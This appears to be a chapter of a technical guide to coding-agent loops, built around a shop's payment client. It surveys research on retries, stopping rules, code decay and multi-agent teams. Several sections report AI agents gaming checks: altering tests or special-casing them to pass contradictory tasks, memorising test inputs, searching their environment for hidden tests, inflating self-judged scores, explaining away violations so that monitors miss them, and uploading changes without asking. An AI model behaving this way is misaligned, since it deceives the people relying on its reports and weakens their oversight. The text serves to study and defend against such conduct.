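But wrong rejections lower the ceiling if the checker also accepts wrong results. If it rejects half of the right results, the ceiling for p = 0.4 and f = 0.1 falls from 87% to 77%. Wrong rejections do the most harm when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data on SWE-bench Verified, using a model judge to screen single patches reduced the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%.

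Rerunning a test is also risky because some tests are flaky, meaning that the same code sometimes passes and sometimes fails. An incorrect client with a 10% chance of passing such a test has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends recording every rerun, and accepts reruns only when the code and the test are unchanged and the fault was in the surrounding systems, such as the network.

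### Revising or starting afresh

The formula describes fresh attempts, but the agent in the payment example revised its previous version each time. When revising, the model can use information from the failed attempt, but it may also keep building on a bad idea.

According to *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), Olausson and colleagues observed that self-repair is often no better than using the same budget for new attempts. Verma tested this with a placebo. Three small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, wrote short Python functions for 378 tasks and had up to eight retries after a failure. The first group of retries started from the original task alone. The second added the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong, which served as the placebo. The third added the failed program and the actual test output, and the fourth also asked for a written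 diagnosis.

| Model size | Start afresh | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Starting afresh worked better than repairing the failed program for the two smaller models and equally well for the largest. Adding test output to a bare notice of failure made no measurable difference. Verma attributes this to anchoring: when the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were near-copies of it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. For the smallest model, repair with test output scored 12 points higher than no retry, but the gain came from having more attempts.

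These results are a poor guide to how a current agent should work, because the models are tiny by present standards, the penalty shrank as first attempts got better, and a short function takes little work to rewrite. Starting over on a larger program, however, discards everything that worked. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), agents built whole applications over three rounds and received a list of failed requirements after each. Scores rose in 82% of the 600 round-to-round steps, and 95% of runs ended with a higher score than they began with. The study had no group that started over, so it shows that revision can work on large programs but not that it works better than starting over.

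Most coding agents revise their code. In Rombaut's sample, six of the nine agents whose model directs the whole loop rely on revision alone. Agentless instead generates 20 separate patches by default and chooses one by majority vote. SWE-agent can combine both methods by running several complete attempts, each with its own revisions, and having a reviewer model pick the best.

Revision was the sensible choice for the payment client because each failure pointed to the line that created the key. If the same test had kept failing, the shop would have done better to restore the original file and start a new session. The new session could include a one-sentence note about what went wrong but leave out the failed code. This would remove the text that the small models copied, though Verma didn't test that combination.

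### When to stop

A loop needs rules for stopping that the harness can enforce, since the model may stop too early or continue without getting anywhere. For the payment client they could be:

- **Pass.** Stop when all the tests and the trial purchase pass.
- **No progress.** If two rounds in a row fail the same tests with the same messages, start afresh once. If that fails in the same way, stop.
- **Budget spent.** Stop when the rounds, time or money set beforehand run out.
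- **Ask a person.** Stop if the tests contradict the specification, or if the next step needs a decision that the specification doesn't make.

Under the formula, stopping at the first result that passes the check loses nothing, since a later accepted result is no more likely to be right. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping there gave about the same success as using the whole budget and cost 5% to 25% less. The harness should run the final check itself, on a clean copy. In *ExecCritic* (2026), the harness resets the workspace before each check, applies the patch and runs the same test in every round. If the patch passes, the run ends without another decision by the agent.

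The rule about progress matters because failed runs tend to be long. Studies that Rombaut reviews found that failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones, often repeated the same actions, and could use up to four times the resources. In Verma's experiment, about half the possible gain came within the first two retries and almost none after the seventh. A harness can detect repetition by comparing each patch and list of failures with the previous ones. It should allow for a round that fixes one fault and exposes another, as round two did here. Later revisions can also break working code, which is a reason to save each version.

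A budget can also be too tight. In the study of whole applications, one model often reached the 90-minute limit in its first round with parts of the program unfinished, which lowered its score. An agent warned before the limit can use the remaining time to leave the code working.

ExecCritic also lets the agent submit a patch that fails the test if the agent judges the test incomplete or wrong. That is reasonable in an experiment, where official tests check the patch afterwards. In the shop, it would let the agent overrule its own acceptance test, so a person should decide whether to accept the patch.

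The cost of a mistake is another reason to involve a person. With p = 0.4 and f = 0.1, the checker accepts 6.7 right results for every wrong one. If a client that charges customers twice would cost the shop more than 6.7 times what a working client is worth, passing the tests isn't enough to justify deploying the code. With p = 0.1, that threshold falls to 1.1 times. Most shops would lose more than that from double charges, so someone should read the patch before it goes live, even if it passes every test.

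## How repeated revision goes wrong

The formula for retries assumes that the agent's chance of success and the rate of false acceptance stay the same from round to round. Both can get worse over many rounds. Earlier rounds leave messier code and a record of mistakes, which make the next attempt harder. An agent that keeps revising until a checker accepts its work may also end up with work that fits the checker's criteria better than the user's needs.

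### Code that gets harder to change

Suppose the payment client works and the shop keeps asking for new features, such as a second provider, gift cards and refunds. The quickest way to add each one is another branch inside charge(). The tests may pass after every change, yet after ten changes the function may be too tangled for a programmer or the agent to edit safely.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of decay with 36 programming problems that arrive in stages, 196 stages in all. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add more programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes, so an agent that built its first version around Python has to rework it. At each stage, the agent extends its own earlier code without seeing the tests or the earlier conversation.

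One of their two measures, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The other, erosion, describes how far the program's complexity has collected in a few functions. Each function has a mass,

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through it. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose CC exceeds 10. For example, one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. Ten functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each also have a combined mass of 200, so a program made of all eleven has an erosion of 0.5.

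Across 15 models, up to GPT-5.5, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, with an identical pair of branches for each of seven options. In a trace, this decay appears as repeated edits to the same function, each adding another variant of code that is already there.

Human projects also decay, but less. Erosion averaged 0.34 across 473 open-source Python projects, compared with 0.68 for the agents, and rose in 53% of the human projects. The comparison is rough because the agents started from nothing and added a whole feature at each stage, while the human figures come from samples of saved changes to existing projects.

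No agent solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of stages. That score includes the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Counting only each stage's new tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%. Agents passed the basic tests less often as problems went on (64.6% of stages at first, 35.5% at the end), though later stages may simply have been harder.

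Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. The prompt cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages the model fully solved fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. With such prompts, code generally started cleaner and then decayed at about the same rate as without them, but GPT-5.4's code improved from start to end.

Revision can also remove protections. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) gave GPT-4o ten samples of C and Java code that experts and scanning tools had found secure. The model revised each sample ten times under each of four kinds of instruction: make it faster, add features, make it more secure, or just improve it. Nobody reviewed the code between rounds. They report 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but this figure is hard to interpret because the code had no known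 vulnerabilities at the start. The average counts are clearer, rising from 2.1 vulnerabilities per sample in the first rounds to 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

Requests for features produced the most vulnerabilities (158 of 387). Requests for security produced the fewest, but even they produced 38. Requests for speed produced the most critical ones. In one case, the model removed a bounds check in the first round to save time, and by the seventh it had written a memory system with several serious faults. A 10% increase in complexity tended to come with about 14% more vulnerabilities, so erosion may also be a security problem.

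GPT-4o is an old model, and ten samples is a small number. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 24 programs and three newer models: GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. After ten rounds, a security scanner found more serious vulnerabilities than at the start in 4.2% to 10.5% of runs, depending on the model. But a scanner can miss vulnerabilities because it recognizes only known patterns. For instance, when a user asked for simpler code, a model deleted the function that validated user input, and the scanner reported nothing because the remaining code matched none of its rules. Reviewers can look in the trace for checks that were deleted in a round meant to do something else.

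The researchers counted such hidden losses by having Claude Opus 4.5 review the code from before and after the ten rounds. They then compared several protections on GPT-5-Nano.

| Protection during revision | Runs that ended with more hidden security problems |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 10.4% |
| Self-criticism and rewriting | 10.4% |
| Scanner must find nothing new | 20.8% |
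| Tests must pass | 22.9% |
| Scanner and tests together | 12.5% |
| Full system | 2.1% |

The full system first lists the protections in the code, such as validation functions and permission checks, and rejects any revision that removes an important one without adding an equivalent. It also runs the tests and the scanner, limits the size of each change and passes on lessons from rejected versions. It completed only 77% of the requested revisions, while the unprotected loop completed them all. Chen and colleagues suspect that a clean scan leads the model to attempt larger rewrites, which would explain why results were worse with the scanner than with no protection. With so few programs and a single model as judge, that difference could also be due to chance. Either way, there is no sign that a scanner or a test suite alone prevents these losses.

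### A judge with the same blind spots

If one copy of a model writes a text and another copy scores it, both may treat the same weakness as a strength. Revision can then raise the score without improving the text, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's scores for its own revisions can keep rising when human scores do not. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. A model revised each of 23 personal essays from college applications five times, guided by comments and scores from the same model. People with a humanities background graded the essays by the same written criteria. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions of one essay. With GPT-3.5, the model's scores climbed well above the human scores, which levelled off and then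 fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

When GPT-3.5 scored one essay at a time without the history, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the judge was not simply lenient. The researchers then varied whether the writer and the judge saw one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores for its later essays went up.

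The experiment is old, and its numbers can't be used to predict what a current model would do. Newer evidence bears on it only indirectly. In the security comparison above, self-criticism left GPT-5-Nano's hidden losses almost unchanged, and Iyengar's model judges often accepted the same wrong answers. Neither experiment compared a judge's scores with human scores from round to round.

In a trace, this failure looks like success because the score keeps rising. A team can check for it by saving every version and later having a judge that hasn't seen the revision history score them one at a time, in random order. If those scores level off while the loop's own scores keep climbing, the extra rounds are probably wasted. For a newer model, it is sensible to have people grade a few versions as well.

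### Passing the test instead of doing the task

Persuasive wording doesn't change a test's result, but an agent can still pass a test suite without doing the task. Suppose the shop had mistyped the lost-reply test so that it required two charges. To pass, a client would have to charge customers twice, which violates the specification. The agent should stop and report that the test contradicts the specification.

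In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks, including 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified, so that they conflicted with the written task descriptions. In one version they changed a single expected value, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The agents were told to follow the description over the tests, to leave the tests unchanged and to stop if the tests were flawed, so any agent that passed had violated its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with a changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with a changed value. Some agents altered the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tests as special cases.

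These rates come from tasks where an honest pass was impossible, so they are weak evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary work. They don't establish intent either. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 followed a wrong test and wrote that this kept the software compatible with older uses. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misunderstood the task, and a second model monitoring the run accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of violations on the short problems but only 42% to 65% in the larger projects. Warning signs in a trace include edits to test files, code that mentions values from the tests, and arguments that the specification doesn't really apply.

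Hiding the tests reduced violations to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary problems. Making the tests readable but not editable restored ordinary performance and prevented tampering, though agents could still write code that treated the test cases specially. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's violation rate from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on larger ones. On the larger problems, giving agents a phrase they could submit to end the run and call for a person lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The shop's rule about stopping when the tests contradict the specification should therefore include an action the agent can take, as well as the instruction.

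Correct tests can mislead too. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests then combined those features in ways that the specification already required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The gap is

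Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, so they differed only on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines. On tasks over 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, when a program passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

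It is safer to read the gap as the amount by which visible tests overstate the program's quality than to call all of it reward hacking, as Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI do. One agent did produce a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs, but an agent that tries to make its features work together and fails leaves the same gap.

This would also explain why the two benchmarks seem to conflict. More capable models generally had higher violation rates on the impossible tasks but smaller gaps on the large ones. Greater programming skill helps a model build a sounder database, but it doesn't help when a task has no honest solution.

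Hidden tests also have to be kept out of the agent's reach. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that some frontier models, when given hard coding tasks, searched their surroundings for the solution or the tests. Models differed in whether they did this, how often, and how far they went, and some recognized that they were in a test environment and kept searching. The shop should keep its final tests on a machine the agent can't access.

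### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and the most likely continuation of a history full of mistakes may be another mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number. On each turn, it is given a word and adds that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models handled the first turn almost perfectly, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

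A small, constant error rate would also eventually spoil a long run. To separate that effect from the influence of earlier errors on later answers, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, so increasing size had mostly solved the problem of long contexts, but even these models became less accurate when the history contained errors.

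Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked out each turn independently. A coding agent's situation differs because its earlier mistakes may be in the files it has to edit.

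Newer reasoning models still show the effect on harder tasks. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 of them on eight tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. A failed attempt in the context made later attempts worse, more so in small open models than in frontier ones. The new solutions resembled the failed one, like the near-copies in Verma's experiment, and labelling the draft as incorrect generally didn't prevent this. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, got steadily worse as it revised its own attempts.

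Earlier wrong answers can also mislead a model on problems it usually solves. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt spatial-reasoning problems 50 times each, with and without wrong answers earlier in the conversation. GPT-4.1's success on a problem without wrong answers barely predicted its success after two of them (a correlation of 0.13). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their strengths carried over better. These correlations don't show how far accuracy fell.

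Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that a similar pattern, in which errors build on earlier errors, appeared in about 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% on online shopping and 48% on household tasks. The agents rephrased the same useless search, misjudged their progress or blamed a failure on the wrong cause. The researchers caution that it is often debatable whether a given step was wrong.

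Revision needs to correct the first mistake. *FoE* (2026) argues that within a single stretch of reasoning, later steps keep reusing a wrong value or assumption, so correcting one of them achieves little while the original error remains. If the payment agent had written in its plan that the provider ignores repeated keys, every later edit might build on that. Fixing only the latest failed test would leave that line in the plan, so someone would have to find and remove it.

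The simplest remedy is to remove old turns from the context. This improved accuracy on the running totals, a task that needs only the latest total, but it could delete a decision from an hour ago that a programmer's agent still needs. When asked to recheck their earlier work, Gemma 3 models improved at first and then ran out of context, while Qwen3 reasoning models made new arithmetic errors.

A third approach is to have the agent keep a lesson from each mistake. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent that did this returned to 185 tasks it had earlier got wrong. It solved 18.9% of them in all three later encounters, compared with 9.7% for an agent that simply retried. More than four-fifths of the tasks still had no dependable solution.

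### Comparing the remedies

The table sets five common remedies against the four failures. A dash means that none of these experiments tested the combination.

| Remedy | Decaying code | Shared blind spots | Test exploitation | Errors in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Decay continued | A judge without the history stayed close to human scores | – | Helped on running totals |
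| Tests the agent can't see | Decay continued | – | Nearly eliminated violations | – |
| A checker of another kind | Guarding listed protections helped; a scanner or tests alone did not | – | Model monitors missed many violations in large projects | – |
| A cap on rounds | Proposed, not tested | – | One submission instead of several lowered the average rate from 38% to 33% | – |
| Scheduled clean-up | – | – | – | – |

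Starting a new session clears the model's context but leaves the code it has already written unchanged. In Orlanski and colleagues' experiment, the conversation was cleared after every stage, but the agents still had to work with their own tangled files. A new session is therefore a reasonable response to an agent that keeps repeating itself, but a poor one to a function that has grown to 240 lines.

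Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three rounds before a person reviews the code, because vulnerabilities became more common in later rounds. They did not compare runs with and without that limit, so the choice of three is a judgement. Zhao and colleagues provide some support for having a limit, because additional rounds didn't close the gap between visible and hidden tests, and in several set-ups the worst gaps widened. But a limit can also mean that fewer problems are solved. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the ordinary, solvable problems from 80% to 83%.

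These experiments don't show whether regular clean-up keeps code from decaying. A clean-up is also another revision, so it can introduce faults of its own. Shukla and colleagues' general requests for improvement, some of which asked the model to restructure the code, led to 67 vulnerabilities, 14 of them critical. In Chen and colleagues' example, a request for simpler code led the model to remove the input validation. If the shop has an agent tidy up the payment client, the shop should run all the tests afterwards and read every deleted line, especially those that create and reuse the idempotency key.

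## Working with the user during a run

Few specifications cover everything, so the user usually has more to contribute after the agent has started. The shop with the payment client might supply a missing requirement, such as how long to wait between retries, or choose between options, such as cancelling an order or putting it on hold when a payment fails. It might also correct a mistake, such as the double charge after a double click, or change a requirement by asking for two retries instead of three.

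When a user changes a requirement during a run, the acceptance tests for it need to change too. Two of the shop's tests expect four requests, the original and three retries, when every request fails. If the shop now asks for two retries but doesn't update those tests, a correct client will make three requests and fail them, and the agent may restore the third retry to pass.

### When to ask, assume or stop

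A question takes up the user's attention, and the run may sit idle until the answer arrives. A wrong guess costs the work of undoing it. If p is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, C the cost of undoing it and q the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

pC > q

Suppose a question takes up ten minutes of the shop's time. The agent has a 30% chance of guessing the wrong waiting time, which would take five minutes to change. The expected loss is 1.5 minutes, so the agent should guess and state the guess in its summary, where the shop can correct it. If the agent guesses how the shop's database identifies an order, it has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the mistake would take three hours to undo. The expected loss is 36 minutes, so the agent should ask. Nobody knows the chance of error or the time needed to fix it this precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough to decide.

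A guess tends to become harder to undo during a run, as later work builds on it. The best time for the agent to ask questions is therefore before the first edit, when it can also ask several at once. It should stop and wait for an answer if the specification contradicts itself or if nobody could undo a wrong guess.

An agent shouldn't ask the user questions that a tool can answer more reliably. In *Agentic Qwen*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models with simulated users who sometimes tried to mislead them. In one scenario, a passenger on a delayed flight demands cash, although standard members get only a voucher. The agent has to look up the passenger's membership instead of taking their word for it. The agent should still ask the user about preferences that no tool can look up, such as whether the shop would rather cancel an order or hold it.

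### Requirements that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when a user reveals the requirements gradually. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering six kinds of task, and split each into pieces. One instruction asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long he needs to get ready. GPT-4o-mini, simulating the user, then reveals at most one more fact per message. A model that answers before it is given the melting rate will probably say three hours, and must then correct that to five.

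Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each instruction ten times in each form. Scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction came piece by piece. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on Python functions and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. The rewording explains little of the drop, since models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message.

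The loss came mostly from inconsistency. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. In smaller experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem, and reducing the randomness in the models' replies did little to fix it.

Laban and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to models answering too early. The models filled gaps with assumptions, proposed complete solutions and kept relying on them after new facts had made them wrong. Translation didn't suffer, because a model can translate each new sentence without reworking the earlier ones. Programming is more vulnerable, since one new requirement can change the whole design.

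The researchers also tried repeating the requirements. The table gives GPT-4o's average score on code, database queries, mathematics and tool requests.

| How GPT-4o received the requirements | Average score |
|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
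| One piece per message, then a final message listing them all | 76.6 |

Giving the model a final list of every requirement recovered about half the loss. Using the same list in a new conversation raised the score by another 14 points, which suggests that the old conversation lowered performance even when the model had all the requirements.

The simulated user always supplied every requirement by the end and never misunderstood or gave up, so Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse. But real users can do things this one couldn't, such as point out that an early answer is wrong. The models also weren't told that more information was coming, whereas a developer can instruct an agent to ask questions before it starts.

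### Whether newer models still lose their way

Newer models also do worse when an instruction comes in pieces, though apparently by less than older ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated Laban and colleagues' comparison in September 2026 with five models on the same six kinds of task. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. These figures shouldn't be compared with those from Laban and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4o lost about 28 points, because the set-up matters a great deal. Li and colleagues also limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, which may have handicapped some models, and neither of the two newer models is its maker's latest.

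Other evidence suggests that the loss is avoidable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) studied systems that look up documents before answering. Most did worse when the question came as a series of clues, but at least one model kept nearly all of its performance. With some search methods, combining the conversation into one request eliminated the loss. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) rewarded models in training for correct answers and for holding back when they lacked information. These models handled instructions given in pieces much better.

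Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but misinterpret what the user means. Laban and colleagues' results partly support this, since the models did well with the full list. But a model's earlier replies matter too. Li and colleagues replayed about 3,000 of the conversations with the same user messages and replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". This corrected 51% of the failures on tasks with a right-or-wrong result but turned 15% of the successes into failures.

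Scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points across all models and tasks, recovering a small part of the loss. They rose by 22 points on tool requests but fell by 13 on code, presumably because the deleted replies contained useful work. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and in 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. How close that reply was to the end made almost no difference, so simply deleting the oldest messages is a poor remedy.

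### When the user has to act as well

In all these experiments, the user only supplied information. On a support call, the user may also have to do something that the agent can't. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on such calls to a phone company. The agent can look up and change the user's account, but only the user, played by GPT-4.1, can operate the phone. If mobile data isn't working, the agent might have to enable roaming on the account and get the user to turn off airplane mode. The test then checks whether the phone works.

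In 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Barres and colleagues then gave the agent control of the phone as well, which raised GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. Much of the difficulty was therefore in guiding the user. Even without a user, success fell as the tasks required more actions.

Leading models have since come close to solving every task in the test. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a table of scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. Small models remain far behind, although training helps. Lyu and colleagues' model with 8 billion parameters solved 53.5% of the phone tasks, compared with 7.9% for an ordinary model of the same size. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has added a harder set in which the agent must find the relevant information in a collection of documents. The best result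 it reports on that set is 37.4%, by GPT-5.5, which succeeded in all four attempts on only 20.6% of the tasks.

Some of the improvement in older scores may come from better tests. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* notes faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the benchmark's predecessor, and Sierra has since corrected tasks in the airline, retail and phone sets. In 3 of 50 phone conversations that Barres and colleagues checked by hand, the simulated user made an error that prevented the agent from solving the task. If that rate still held, a score of 99.3% would hardly be possible, so either the simulator has improved or the small sample overstated the problem.

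A near-perfect score shows that an agent can guide a cooperative user through known faults. The simulated user follows instructions without planning anything, and its goal stays fixed. Barres and colleagues also acknowledge that the test doesn't properly represent the gap between an expert and a novice, which requires the expert to work out what the novice believes and adapt the explanation. They did vary the user's character between an office worker who is comfortable with phones and a retired librarian who is easily flustered and shares information only when asked. Agents generally did better with the office worker. With someone like the librarian, an agent that doesn't ask questions may never learn what it needs to know.

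### One developer's record

The developer behind the blog Tech Trenches describes using Claude Code for 17 pull requests that changed about fifty files across two projects. The agent reads the task and the design, then writes a plan, which is the only thing it can edit at this stage. Two other instances of the model criticize the plan, one for architecture and security and the other for coding conventions. The developer reviews it last and reports that something is usually still missing.

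The reviewing agents found 12 problems in the plan for one feature, a redesigned chat page, before any coding began. These included a width change that would have affected every user and a duplicate of a component the project already had. Correcting a line in the plan was presumably much less work than removing the duplicate later would have been.

Across all 17 pull requests, the work still needed 32 corrections after implementation. They included fixes for faults in code and appearance and for process mistakes, such as the agent twice uploading its changes without asking. The 12 and the 32 can't be compared to show how much planning saved, because the 12 covers one feature and the 32 covers all 17 pull requests.

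One correction shows what the user added. The page hid the copy button and the answer-rating buttons from visitors who hadn't logged in. Both reviewing agents approved this because those visitors were supposed to have read-only access. The developer pointed out that rating an answer changes data on the server but copying text doesn't, and had the agent separate the two. The agent was able to make the change in two lines, but it had not questioned the rule on its own.

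The developer turns each correction into a written rule that the agent reads at the start of later sessions. A rule to check every component against the design before building it reportedly removed about 80% of the repeated fixes to appearance. The developer also says none of the 32 faults reached users. All of this is self-reported by one person, with no comparison group and no outside check on the counts.

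Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours also needed human intervention. A success rate for tasks of this length therefore doesn't measure how often agents succeed unattended. The figure alone doesn't show how much help people gave, or whether they were correcting mistakes or making decisions that only they could make.

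### Plan, restate, restart

For work that would be hard to undo, the user and the agent should agree on a plan before the first edit, though a five-minute change doesn't need one. The plan should list the agent's assumptions separately from the user's requirements, so that the user can see which decisions are still open. No experiment described here compares runs with and without such a plan. The evidence for it is the developer's account and Laban and colleagues' finding that early answers built on assumptions cause much of the trouble.

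The evidence for keeping requirements in one place is stronger, because GPT-4o's scores rose when a message restated the requirements. In a coding project, the natural place for them is the specification file. When the shop decides on two retries, it should change the number there and in the two affected tests, then tell the agent to reread the file. If the decision is only in the conversation, the agent may lose it when the harness condenses the history.

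Starting a new session makes sense when the agent keeps returning to an idea the user has rejected, or answers an earlier version of the request. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then starting a new conversation with the result. The user should read that summary before using it, since it may present the agent's guesses as the user's requirements. The new session should also have the saved code. In Li and colleagues' experiment, replacing the earlier replies made results on code worse, so a restart that discards the program along with the conversation could do more harm than good.

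## Dividing the work among several agents

A single agent keeps the whole task in one context, which fills up on long runs, and it does one thing at a time. Several agents can work at once, each with a smaller context, but no agent sees everything the others have learned and decided. This missing information matters more when the parts of the task are closely connected.

### One feature in four arrangements

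Suppose the shop wants to accept gift cards. The work has three parts: a database table that stores each card's balance, a change to the payment client to use up that balance before charging a bank card, and a box on the checkout page for the gift card's code. The request doesn't specify whether the database should store dollars or cents. If the agent that builds the table chooses cents, it stores a $25 card as 2500, and a payment client that reads the balance as dollars will let the customer spend $2,500.

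A single agent would make this choice once and probably still have it in context when it reached the payment client. Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four ways of organizing several agents, which differ in which agents can message which others.

Independent agents exchange no messages. Each of the three would get the request and one part of the work, work on its own copy of the code and hand in the result. A final step would then join the results. No agent would have to wait for another, but they would agree on cents only by chance.

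In a centralized team, an orchestrator splits the task, writes instructions for the workers and receives their results. Some designs have agents bid for the parts instead. The orchestrator can compare the results, send a part back for another round and merge the final versions. A good orchestrator would specify at the start that amounts are in cents. If it doesn't, the workers are unlikely to notice a mismatch in units, because none of them sees the others' code.

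Decentralized agents all message one another over several rounds until they agree on a result. The agent working on the payment client can ask the others which unit the table uses. But every agent has to follow the whole discussion, and harmful ideas can spread through it as easily as useful ones.

A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets workers message each other to a limited extent. The payment agent can ask another worker about cents without waiting for the orchestrator, but the two might agree to rename a field that the orchestrator has already described to the checkout agent.

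| Arrangement | What each agent sees | What agents pass on | Who merges the work | Approximate model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The whole task and all its own work | Nothing | Nobody has to | 10 |
| Independent | The request and its own part | A finished part | A final step that joins the parts | 31 |
| Centralized | The orchestrator's instructions and its own part | Results to the orchestrator | The orchestrator | 62 |
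| Decentralized | Its own part and everyone's messages | Messages to all the others | The agents, by agreement | 61 |
| Hybrid | Instructions, its own part and some messages | Results to the orchestrator, questions to other workers | The orchestrator | 62 plus the direct messages |

The last column gives the number of calls, calculated with Kim and colleagues' formulas, for three agents that each take ten steps per round, with two rounds wherever agents communicate. In a centralized team, n agents taking k steps in each of r rounds make rnk calls, and the orchestrator adds about one per round, so the total is 2 × 3 × 10 + 2 = 62.

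### A comparison with equal budgets

A team that makes six times as many calls might do better just because it does more work. Kim and colleagues therefore gave every arrangement the same prompts, tools and amount of reasoning, about 4,800 tokens per attempt, so a single agent could take more steps than any one member of a team. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran all nine in all five arrangements on four benchmarks, and eight of them on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. The edition they described in January 2026 had 180.

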